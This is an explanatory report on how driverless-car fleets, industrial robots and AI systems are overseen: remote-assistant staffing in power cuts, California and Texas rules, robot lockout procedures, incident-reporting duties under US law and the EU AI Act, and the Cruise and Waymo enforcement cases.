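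The queue can't keep growing at that speed, because cars that are stopped and waiting for an answer don't send new requests. It levels off when requests arrive as fast as the assistants clear them, at 80 a minute. If every moving car sends one request every five minutes, it takes 400 moving cars to produce that many. The other 600 are stopped. Each waits about 7.5 minutes (600 divided by 80) for an answer, then drives for five minutes before it stops again.

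With these numbers, the assistants can keep up only if each car sends a request no more than about once every 12.5 minutes. The company may have no warning that it is near this limit, because its staff seem to have too little work until there is a power outage.

One remedy is to have more assistants ready. The company in the example would need 100 to handle 200 requests a minute, and more than 80 of them would be idle on an ordinary day. It could train office staff to fill in during emergencies, though they might be slower and make more mistakes.

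Another option is to have the cars request confirmation less often. Waymo said after the outage that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This addresses the cause directly and should let the cars through without more staff. But the confirmation requests presumably existed because the software sometimes misread a signal. Removing them is safe only if the cars can distinguish a dark signal from other cases, such as a working signal hidden behind a lorry.

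A company can also take cars off the road before the queue gets long. It could stop accepting new trips once the average wait passes 30 seconds, and send empty cars to park while they can still move. Waymo suspended service in December, but too late to do this.

A geofencing message would probably help less in a large power cut than in Alder Street. The cars have to drive through more dark junctions to leave a district where all the signals have failed, and each junction may prompt another question.

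Police and firefighters are also likely to call the company more often when its cars are stuck. San Francisco's emergency managers later complained of long waits on Waymo's line for first responders. The 30-second rule has no exception for power cuts, so a company now needs either separate staff for that line or a way to put emergency calls ahead of requests from cars. The DMV's regulations also require a redundant communications network, which matters because a power cut can disable mobile masts as well as traffic lights.

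Each company still decides how many assistants to employ. It must explain to the DMV how it decides, but the regulations set no minimum. The DMV could ask each company to repeat the calculation above with its own figures for a citywide outage.

### Who the remote assistants are

The most important of those figures is how often a car asks for help. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a United States senator from Massachusetts, questioned seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote assistants. In a letter to NHTSA on 31 March, he reported that the companies had refused to disclose how often assistants step in, and he asked the agency to investigate (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

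Markey thinks the refusal raises questions about how autonomous the cars are. This seems the weaker part of his case, because a car that contacts a remote assistant once every half-hour is still driving itself the rest of the time. The secrecy is a real problem for emergency planning, though, because a city can't estimate how many cars would stop in its next power cut without knowing how often they contact assistants and how many assistants are available. Markey accepts that remote assistants aren't inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

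He found that companies also differ in where their assistants work, what qualifications they require and how much connection delay they accept. Waymo told him that about 70 assistants, some of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, compared with 25 in the example above. The ratios aren't directly comparable, since Waymo's cars may send requests for help less often.

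Distance matters less for an assistant who only answers questions than for someone steering the car remotely. If the connection adds a quarter of a second, a car at 25 mph travels another 2.8 metres before the message arrives. The delay could cause a crash during remote steering, but it makes little difference when a stationary car is waiting for an assistant to confirm whether a junction is clear.

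Unfamiliarity with local roads is a better reason for concern about overseas staff. An assistant who has never driven in the United States may not know what drivers must do when a school bus's lights are flashing. But the assistant who answered wrongly about the school bus in Austin worked in Michigan, so working in the United States doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Training and testing assistants on the questions they will receive should help more than a rule about location.

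Under California's regulations, a company can assign a request only to an assistant it has trained and certified for that type of request. Training must cover the driving system, the tools the assistant uses and when to pass a problem to somebody else. This should improve the answers, but it complicates staffing when requests surge, because a company with 40 assistants on duty may have only ten certified to deal with a fire scene. Companies write their own courses and certify their own staff, while the DMV receives an outline.

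The licensing rules distinguish between assistants and remote drivers, who steer or brake the vehicle from a distance:

| Requirement in California | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid licence | Valid licence held for the past three years |
| Driving record | No stated limit on violations | No more than one violation point, and no at-fault crash that caused injury or death |
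| Drink- or drug-driving | No stated bar | No conviction in the past ten years |
| DMV permit for the role | Not required | Required |

The regulations don't require the assistant's licence to come from California or even the United States, but companies must record which jurisdiction issued it. The lighter requirements make sense for someone who confirms that a bag is empty, but they are harder to defend when the assistant directs a car past firefighters, because the assistant may then affect the crew's safety as much as a remote driver would.

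During a traffic stop or vehicle inspection, both kinds of remote worker must follow police commands and may not move the vehicle unless an officer tells them to. This rule would probably not have stopped the remote assistant in Santa Monica from moving the car after it hit the girl, because no officer had arrived and no traffic stop was under way. Extending the rule to injury crashes would protect evidence and anyone trapped under the car, provided it made an exception for immediate danger.

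### Texas and California

Texas relies more on what companies declare about their own vehicles. Since May 2026, a state law, SB 2807, has required companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless vehicles commercially. A company must certify, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated system fails. It must also file a plan with the state police department explaining how emergency crews can contact a support specialist, recognise that a vehicle is driving itself and remove it from the road.

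Such a plan resembles California's, but the Texas statute sets no 30-second limit for answering or two-minute limit for directing a fleet away. If the gas leak were in Austin, the fire captain could ask the company to keep its cars out, and a sensible company would do so, but it would have no comparable deadline to meet. Austin can't add one, because Texas law reserves the regulation of automated vehicles to the state.

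The argument for the Texas approach is that nobody yet knows which methods work best. If a company finds that better detection of fire scenes prevents more obstruction than a faster telephone line, it can spend its money on detection. The weakness is that a city learns how well the company chose only when an emergency happens.

The obvious objection to California's deadlines is their cost. Ahmed Banafa, a technology specialist quoted by California Insider, expects the rules to add compliance costs and perhaps slow some launches, though he thinks they give companies a clearer framework. Staffing one desk around the clock for the telephone line takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time employees before holidays and illness. A company with thousands of cars can easily afford this, but it would be a heavy expense for a start-up testing five.

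Companies also objected that the DMV's draft definitions of remote assistants and remote drivers didn't match industry standards, so the department adopted SAE's definitions. The concession was reasonable because a company can now use the same job descriptions in several states. The change also limits the stricter licensing rules to people who steer or brake.

A national standard could remove some of these differences, but it is still some way off. In the meantime, federal law might override a few of California's equipment rules. The guidance NHTSA is drafting is voluntary, so it wouldn't give the captain in Austin a right to an answer within 30 seconds.

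California is adding to its rules with SB 1246, which becomes operative in July 2028, so cities will have to rely on other rules for the next 21 months. Moon (2026), in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*, reports that the state will penalise companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

A penalty based on the length of the obstruction fills a gap in AB 1777, which regulates how quickly a company answers but not how quickly its car gets out of the way. But thirty minutes is generous. American fire-service standards aim for the first engine to reach a fire within about four minutes of setting off. The obstruction on Powell Street lasted eight minutes, twice that long, and would still have fallen far below the threshold. A company needs some time to send a technician to a car that has broken down, so a short deadline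 for every case would be unfair. The state could set a limit of a few minutes for cars that can still move and keep the 30 minutes for those that need a tow truck.

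## When does a safety officer decide in a workplace?

Industrial robots usually work in a cell, an area with fences or sensors that stop the robot when somebody enters. The robot may stop itself at any time, but people decide who enters the cell, when a repair is finished and when the robot restarts. The employer's trained technicians make most of these decisions. A safety officer writes the procedure and steps in when something goes wrong, while a state labour inspector may never see the cell.

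A driverless car at a fire waits for an outsider's permission to move, but in a factory the most important permission often comes from the person who has an arm inside the machine.

### From a jam to a restart

In an invented example, a robot arm lifts hot castings out of a die-casting machine. At 10:05 a casting sticks in the gripper. A technician opens the gate to free it, and a switch on the gate triggers a protective stop, which holds the arm still while the gate is open.

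The protective stop makes it safe to look inside, but not to make repairs. Depending on the type of stop, the motors may still have power. A colleague could shut the gate without noticing the technician, or the technician could wipe a dirty sensor and trigger the signal the program was waiting for.

The next step is therefore lockout, which means cutting off the machine's energy and locking the switches off. The US workplace rule on hazardous energy sets out the order of the steps. The technician shuts the robot down, switches off its electricity and closes the valves that supply compressed air or hydraulic pressure. They padlock each switch and valve and keep the keys. They then release any remaining pressure and prop up the arm so it can't drop. Finally, they try to start the robot from its normal controls to confirm that nothing happens.

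If three people work in the cell, each adds a lock, and the robot can't restart until the last of them has finished. Under the US rule, only the person who applied a lock may normally remove it. If that person has gone home with the key, the employer may remove the lock by following a written procedure. The employer must verify that the person has left the site, try to reach them, and make sure they know the lock was removed before they next start work.

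By 10:40 the casting is out. Before removing the locks, the technician walks through the cell to check for tools and people, since someone may be crouching behind the die-casting machine. A reset button outside the cell, with a clear view into it, then cancels the stop, but the robot starts only when someone uses a second control. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, and finds that the new edition lists this restart interlock as a separate safety function. The interlock is meant to keep the robot from moving just because somebody has shut the gate or the power has come back.

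A camera with good software is a useful second check, but it should not replace the walk through the cell. Suppose it misses one person in 1,000, and somebody is still inside at one restart in 500. A cell that restarts 5,000 times a year would then start with an undetected person inside about once a century, and a company with 1,000 such cells would have about ten such starts a year. The padlock protects the technician even when the camera is wrong.

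Lockout is slow. If the robot jams 20 times in an eight-hour shift and each lockout takes ten minutes, the cell loses 200 of its 480 minutes, and somebody will soon be tempted to reach in without it. The US rule allows other effective protection instead of lockout for minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and part of normal production, which gives employers a reason to describe too many repairs as minor. A tool that lets workers free the casting from outside the fence would help, as would a gripper that jams less.

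### Who can stop the work?

The safety officer's power comes mostly from the employer. US federal law doesn't require most private companies to have a safety officer. British employers must appoint a competent person to help them meet their safety duties, but this person can only advise the company. A production manager can therefore often overrule the safety officer, although the employer remains answerable for the result. In the United States, a technician's padlock locking out a machine may bind the company more firmly than an emailed instruction from the safety officer. A company that wants its safety officer's decisions to hold should put the officer's power to stop a robot cell in writing, and should not let the manager whose output suffers from the stoppage authorize the restart.

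Any worker can press an emergency-stop button, but the law protects a refusal to go back into a robot's cell only under certain conditions. Under US federal rules, a worker may refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, there is no time to get an inspector, and, where possible, they have asked the employer to fix the problem and the employer has not done so. British law protects workers who leave or refuse to return because they reasonably believe the danger is serious and imminent. Both laws protect workers from punishment, but neither puts them in charge of the machine, so the employer could ask someone else to do the job.

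That person may be a temporary worker. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 114 robot-related injury claims from the temporary-help industry, 98 of them by people working in manufacturing. They note that temporary workers often lack safety training and don't know the site. A person in their first week is also unlikely to refuse a supervisor's request, even when the law allows it.

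Labour inspectors have public authority, but US and British inspectors use it differently:

| | United States, federal law | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can do about a serious danger | Ask the employer to remove it, warn the workers, and recommend that the government seek a court order | Issue a prohibition notice on the spot |
| Legal test | Death or serious harm could come before ordinary enforcement removes the danger | The activity involves a risk of serious personal injury |
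| Who forbids the work | A federal judge | The inspector |
| How the employer can object | Argue against the order in court | Appeal to an employment tribunal within 21 days; the notice normally stays in force meanwhile |
| When work may resume | When the court's order allows | When the employer has put right the matters in the notice |

The British procedure suits a robot cell better, because the robot could injure somebody while lawyers prepare a court application. But an inspector who misunderstands the machine could shut down a safe production line, and the company would bear the cost until a tribunal hears the appeal. Some American states give inspectors stronger powers than federal law does. In California, inspectors can prohibit the use of a machine without going to court first if it presents an imminent hazard.

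Under a British prohibition notice, an employer may be able to restart work without the inspector's approval. The employer decides whether it has fixed the problem, and commits an offence if it resumes work without having done so. This avoids waiting days for a second visit, but it leaves the decision to the company that let the danger arise. After an accident, an inspector can also require the employer to leave the machine untouched until the inspector has examined it.

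These powers have little effect in a plant that no inspector visits. Inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, fell in 2025, according to a New York Times report that Mehta cites in the trade magazine ISHN.

### Deaths involving robots

The best US count of deaths comes from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years by searching descriptions of fatal work injuries in a national census for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then reading each case to confirm that a robot was involved.

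| Deaths by task and type of robot | Number |
|---|---|
| **Task** | |
| Unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting | 12 |
| Other maintenance that the description specified | 5 |
| Maintenance of an unspecified kind | 7 |
| No mention of maintenance | 17 |
| **Type of robot** | |
| Die-casting or injection-moulding | 6 |
| Forklift | 4 |
| Welding | 4 |
| Press | 3 |
| Other types, which privacy rules kept out of the published figures | 13 |
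| Not stated | 11 |

At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. Thirty-four involved stationary robots, and in 32 a robot moving under its own power hit the person. One worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when an injection-moulding machine began a cycle automatically, and another was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again. These cases support Layne's recommendation of a complete power shutdown and lockout for non-routine work on traditional robots.

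Experience doesn't always protect workers either. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, described a die-casting operator whom a hydraulic robot pinned against a safety pole in July 1984. He had 15 years' experience, and many considered him among the most skilled of about 66 operators at working with the plant's two robots. Sanderson and colleagues called this the first publicly documented robot death in the United States, though Layne dates an earlier one to 1979. In the 1979 case, the robot kept working for another 30 minutes before anyone found the man.

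Nobody recorded how long people spent near robots, so these figures can't be used to calculate the risk per hour of maintenance. If maintenance made up a tenth of that time, its death rate per hour would be about 13 times the rate for other work. The share of deaths whose descriptions mentioned maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but the descriptions also became more detailed, so the rise may not be real.

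Other counts differ. EHS Today reports that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research institute where Layne worked, had earlier identified at least 61 deaths for the shorter period 1992–2015. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) found 27 deaths in OSHA incident reports for 1984–2013. The count probably depends heavily on what is classed as a robot, and Layne thinks that 41 may be too low. Robot deaths are rare by any of these counts, compared with the 5,070 deaths from work injuries in the United States in 2024.

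There seems to be no newer national count of deaths, and NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* still cites Layne's. Newer studies cover injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015–2022. The 54 involving stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while the 23 involving mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures.

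Suresh and colleagues found many more injuries, 1,076, because they used insurance claims, which include minor injuries. They also found that annual claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and suggest that better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but the study can't separate the effect of standards from the effects of changes in technology or the workforce. They classified 76% of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but this isn't a figure for modern robots that share a workspace with people, because the claims go back to 2001 and the category included ordinary welding and material handling.

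None of these studies shows how dangerous AI-controlled machines are. Most of Layne's cases seem to involve traditional industrial robots, and an insurance claim of one to three sentences rarely records what software was running. The Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a code for "autonomous or robotic system failure" with its data for 2023, and now separates injuries in normal operation from those during maintenance or malfunction. This should help, but the failure code may not cover a robot that crushes a technician while following its program. The records would also need to state whether the controller was a fixed program or a learned model, and which version was running.

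### Robots outside the cage

When a robot shares a workspace with people, its own sensors and limits must provide much of the protection that a fence would. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which replaced the 2011 edition, drops the term "collaborative robot" in favour of "collaborative application" because safety depends on the whole job. For example, a slow, low-force arm is still dangerous if it is holding a knife.

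In one method of sharing space, a scanner measures how far away people are and stops the robot before they can reach it. A simplified version of the distance it needs is

S = h(t + v/b) + vt + v²/2b + m

where h is the person's walking speed, t the system's reaction time, v the robot's speed, b its braking rate and m a margin for measurement error. With a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a braking rate of 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the distance is 1.3 metres. A safety officer can check this figure with a stopwatch and a tape measure.

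The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I covers those with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 millimetres per second. All others are Class II, and their safety functions must normally meet a stricter reliability level of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, could still have up to six such failures a year in one safety function, though a failure hurts someone only if they are within reach.

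Robots that balance need a different standard. BSI, the British standards body, says ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. Serbia's standards institute (2025) listed the proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, which the committee's members were reviewing. A project to adopt it in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. A committee draft normally needs at least one more public vote, so safety officers can't yet rely on ISO 25785-1 as a settled standard.

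The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose travel a person controls entirely. A second part, still to come, will cover integrating these robots into a workplace, and a safety officer probably needs that part more. ISO lists a separate draft for industrial mobile robots that don't balance.

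Lockout also works differently for a balancing robot. It runs on a battery, so switching off the supply at the wall doesn't cut its power, and a technician has to make it kneel or attach it to a hoist before disconnecting the battery. Wheeled machines can be hazardous to shut off too. In one of the Ohio claims, an employee reached under an automated vehicle for its safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

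Liu (2026) notes in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that the EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. ISO standards are voluntary, but this regulation will bind manufacturers that sell machines in the EU. An outside body must assess any machine in which a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping a robot arm. The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions, which the manufacturer or operator can use to show an authority what was running.

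The wording leaves some gaps. A learned model that only chooses which box to lift performs no safety function in the usual sense, so this assessment may not cover it. Lawyers can also argue about whether a model the manufacturer trained once and then froze is "self-evolving". ISO 10218 won't settle this because its table of links to EU law still refers to the older Machinery Directive, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Liu reports that the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products begin in August 2028, so they won't fill the gaps for at least 18 months.

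### Can a safety officer assess a machine that learns?

A safety officer can read a conventional robot's program and watch the robot repeat the same movement. A learned controller may produce a different movement each time, and an update can change its behaviour. Sceptics can therefore argue that the officer's approval means little, because the officer doesn't understand the machine and may have approved an earlier version.

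Liu also points out that the company supplying the model may control what the robot can do, while the injuries happen at someone else's workplace. Updates to a shared model could spread to many workplaces faster than regulators can adapt. Liu acknowledges that most such systems are still in research, pilots or early commercial use, so these concerns are mainly about the future.

Engineers usually reply that the officer doesn't need to understand the learned controller if a separate, simpler system limits what it can do. Suppose an update makes the robot in the example above move at 1.5 metres per second. The distance it needs rises from 1.3 to about 1.9 metres, so a scanner still set to 1.3 metres would react too late. But if a separate safety function stops the robot whenever it exceeds 1 metre per second, the officer's original calculation still holds, whatever the update changed.

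This is the best reply for hazards that depend on speed, force or position. It doesn't help much when a robot stays within every limit but stacks a crate so badly that the crate later falls on someone. It is also weaker for balancing robots, because the controller that keeps the robot upright is part of what keeps people safe. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall can topple in any direction, people need to stay at least 1.7 metres away, so they can't work beside it.

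Another reply is to reassess the robot after each change. British employers must already review their risk assessments after a significant change. The EU regulation requires a fresh assessment for some modifications, which it treats as creating a new machine, but only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan them. Routine updates may therefore not qualify, so the employer needs to write its own rule into the purchase contract, for instance that no update goes live until the manufacturer has described it and the safety officer has accepted it.

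Reassessment after an update is practical only if it is in proportion to what changed. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires checksums for safety settings. A checksum is a short code that the software calculates from the settings, and it changes if any of them does. If the checksum is the same after an update, the officer can concentrate on testing how the robot handles its tasks. If it has changed, somebody has to check the distances, speeds and stopping times again. The checksum can't show whether the original settings were right.

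Watching the robot work for a while after an update won't establish that it is safe. To show with 95% confidence that it has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company would need about three million hours of operation without one. With 200 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year, this would take two and a half years, and there would be many more updates in that time. Testing in simulation can add hours faster, but only for the situations that the simulation represents accurately.

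Blocking all updates is also risky, because some fix faults or close security holes. A safety officer could try each update on one robot in a fenced area and keep the previous version ready. If a robot keeps learning while it works, there is no separate moment to reassess it. The officer should ask the manufacturer either to switch off that learning around people or to release what the robot has learned as an update that somebody can test.

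## When must regulators be told, and when can they stop the machines?

Unlike a safety officer, who can watch a robot work, a regulator usually learns what a machine did hours or weeks later, often from the operator's report. The operator reports what happened, and the regulator decides whether the machines may keep operating. The regulator can enforce its decision by restricting or suspending a permit, or by requiring a recall.

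### What operators must report

One accident can trigger several duties, each with its own deadline.

| Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious US crash of a driverless car, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or hits a pedestrian | 5 days | NHTSA | Current version since June 2025 |
| Less serious US crash with property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | NHTSA | Current version since June 2025 |
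| Either kind of crash in California | Same deadlines | California DMV, as well as NHTSA | Rules of April 2026 |
| Driverless car immobilised on a California road | Quarterly report | California DMV | Rules of April 2026 |
| Police notice of noncompliance in California | 72 hours after receipt, or 24 if the officer asks for priority review | California DMV | Since 1 July 2026 |
| Safety defect in a vehicle | 5 working days after the company determines that it exists | NHTSA, with a same-day copy to the California DMV | Now |
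| Death of a US worker | 8 hours | OSHA | Now |
| US worker admitted to hospital, or who loses a limb, finger or eye | 24 hours | OSHA | Now |
| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system in the EU | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 after serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Deadlines for reporting an accident generally run from when the company learns of it. Employers don't have to report a crash on a public road to OSHA unless it happens in a construction zone. So if a driverless lorry kills a worker on an ordinary street, OSHA's eight-hour deadline may not apply, and the company has five days to tell NHTSA.

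Until June 2025, companies had to report a serious crash to NHTSA within a day. They now have longer, which should make the first report more complete, but a fleet with a dangerous fault can keep driving in the meantime. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* adopts the federal deadlines and keeps the June 2025 requirements in place there even if NHTSA rescinds its order.

A regulator learns little about handoffs from crash reports. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025 and 186 more by early October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries, and only two involved a first-responder vehicle. A car that drives through a police cordon without hitting anything triggers no crash report, so the regulator has to hear about it from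 the police, the press or a member of the public. Members of the public can complain to either agency through the links on the California DMV's *Report an Autonomous Vehicle Incident or Safety Concern*.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

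The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The deadlines in the table are upper limits, and an incomplete first report is acceptable. The provider must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A company that updates every robot overnight after an accident could breach this rule. It should at least keep one robot unchanged, including its software.

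The EU postponed most of these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a part of the Act that generally applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems start later, so in practice the reporting duty probably does too. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

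Articles 26 and 73 hardly apply to driverless cars because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval law. Lawmakers disagreed about how the Act should overlap with machinery law, so makers of factory robots should check in the amended text whether these articles apply to them directly.

### When the deployer has to stop

Article 26(5) requires deployers to act before anyone gets hurt. In an invented example, a gas company's robot closes a valve at a pumping station when it detects a leak. An engineer finds that the robot missed two small leaks in fog, although the staff had followed the manual. Nobody was injured and the gas supply was never interrupted, so there was no serious incident to report under Article 73.

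The gas company still has reason to think that using the robot as instructed may create an unacceptable risk. It must therefore tell the manufacturer or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the robot for as long as the suspension lasts. If a missed leak later causes an explosion that seriously injures someone, the company must immediately tell the manufacturer first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the manufacturer, the gas company itself must report under Article 73.

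Suspending a leak-detecting robot may leave nobody checking for leaks. Article 26(5) doesn't specify what should replace the robot, so the company needs a plan beforehand, such as sending staff round with gas detectors.

The authority can evaluate the robot too. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the robot within at most 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall covers robots that customers already have and can include disabling them. If the company doesn't act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the robot in its country. It can also require action on a robot that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

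Fifteen working days is a long time to leave a faulty leak detector running, and the quickest way to stop it under the Act depends on the deployer. But the deployer loses money by stopping, and it is the first to judge whether the risk is high enough. Breaching Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but an authority can impose it only if it learns that the deployer knew of the danger.

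### The Cruise case

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing the road at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked from about 19 mph, but too late to slow down much before it hit her.

The car stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

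The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by moving out of traffic. It had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been a serious collision and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

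By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Company representatives met officials from the city, the DMV and NHTSA that day, planning to play the video without commentary. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, a poor internet connection disrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise told the officials that the car had dragged the woman.

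The DMV's account was worse for Cruise. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the pull-over from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video, and Quinn Emanuel thought it probably had. The DMV received a full copy on 13 October. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, which a bad connection can't explain. Cruise's public statement described how the car had braked but didn't mention what happened next.

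On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without drivers, with immediate effect. It said the cars weren't safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive resigned.

| Who acted | Reason | Payment |
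|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | Cruise withheld information about the crash | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

These payments total about $2.1 million, little for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. The suspension cost far more, because Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and cost of expansion, so the crash probably wasn't the only reason.

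Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had paid to investigate, reported in January 2024 that it had found no deliberate attempt to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. Cruise's later admission to the Justice Department is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on poor judgement and internet problems.

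The car misread the collision and so chose the wrong safe state, pulling over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise had a good record of what happened, including the full video within hours, but it did not give regulators proper notice, and officials had to discover the most serious fact for themselves. An operator should state the most serious fact in the first line of a written report and send the video as evidence.

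California's current rules don't fully cover this kind of crash. A car must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years, but the dragging happened after the collision. Although the DMV can ask for later footage, the minimum recording period should also cover what the car does afterwards, until somebody has made the scene safe.

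### Restriction, suspension and recall

The DMV now has milder options than full suspension. It can cut the number of cars, their hours or their operating area, bar them from certain types of road, or require a test driver on board. It can do so immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. Misrepresenting safety information is still a ground for immediate suspension. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. For less urgent grounds, the DMV gives 30 days' written notice of a suspension.

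In November 2026 the DMV used these powers against Waymo. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them on Interstate 280. Potter dates this to 6 November, while Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, puts it on the 10th. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, and announced the order six days later.

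Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, and Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept given what had happened earlier in the year. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a car that drove a couple through a construction zone in May while police chased it. Waymo paused its freeway service that month and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It returned to freeways in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes. The DMV says the November incidents happened despite Waymo's corrective measures and an earlier restriction.

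In July, Waymo decided for itself when to lift its pause. Under the order, it must satisfy the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. The order covers only California, but Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It still runs on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week, so the restriction is much less severe than what happened to Cruise.

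A federal recall, by contrast, obliges the company to fix a defect, but the vehicles can usually stay on the road while the repair is being prepared. NHTSA can order a recall, though companies normally file a "voluntary" one first, as Waymo did over the school buses. For a driverless car, the repair is often a software update that needs no visit to a garage.

At the end of November, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to follow police hand signals to stay stopped. Waymo had already sent out an update for the second fault that month, after a collision involving an officer directing traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company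 was still working on the freeway fault.

California's rules let the DMV immediately suspend cars solely because their driving system is under an open federal recall. The DMV might therefore be able to stop Waymo's whole California fleet until the freeway repair is ready. Barring the cars from freeways seems more proportionate, because that would keep them out of closed freeway lanes. It wouldn't be enough for the hand-signal fault if the update didn't work, since officers direct traffic mostly on ordinary streets.

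### One notice, from the officer to the remedy

The DMV imposes restrictions in response to patterns of failures, and police notices are one way it finds those patterns. In a hypothetical example, an officer in San Mateo sees a driverless car run a red light at 16:00 on a Friday while people are crossing. The officer pulls the car over and speaks to the company's remote staff through the car's voice device.

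The officer fills in the notice with the alleged violation, the time and place, and the car's number plate, and confirms that the automated system was driving. Because the car could have hit somebody, the officer marks the notice for priority review. The officer then puts it in the place listed for the car's registration documents in the company's First Responder Interaction Plan.

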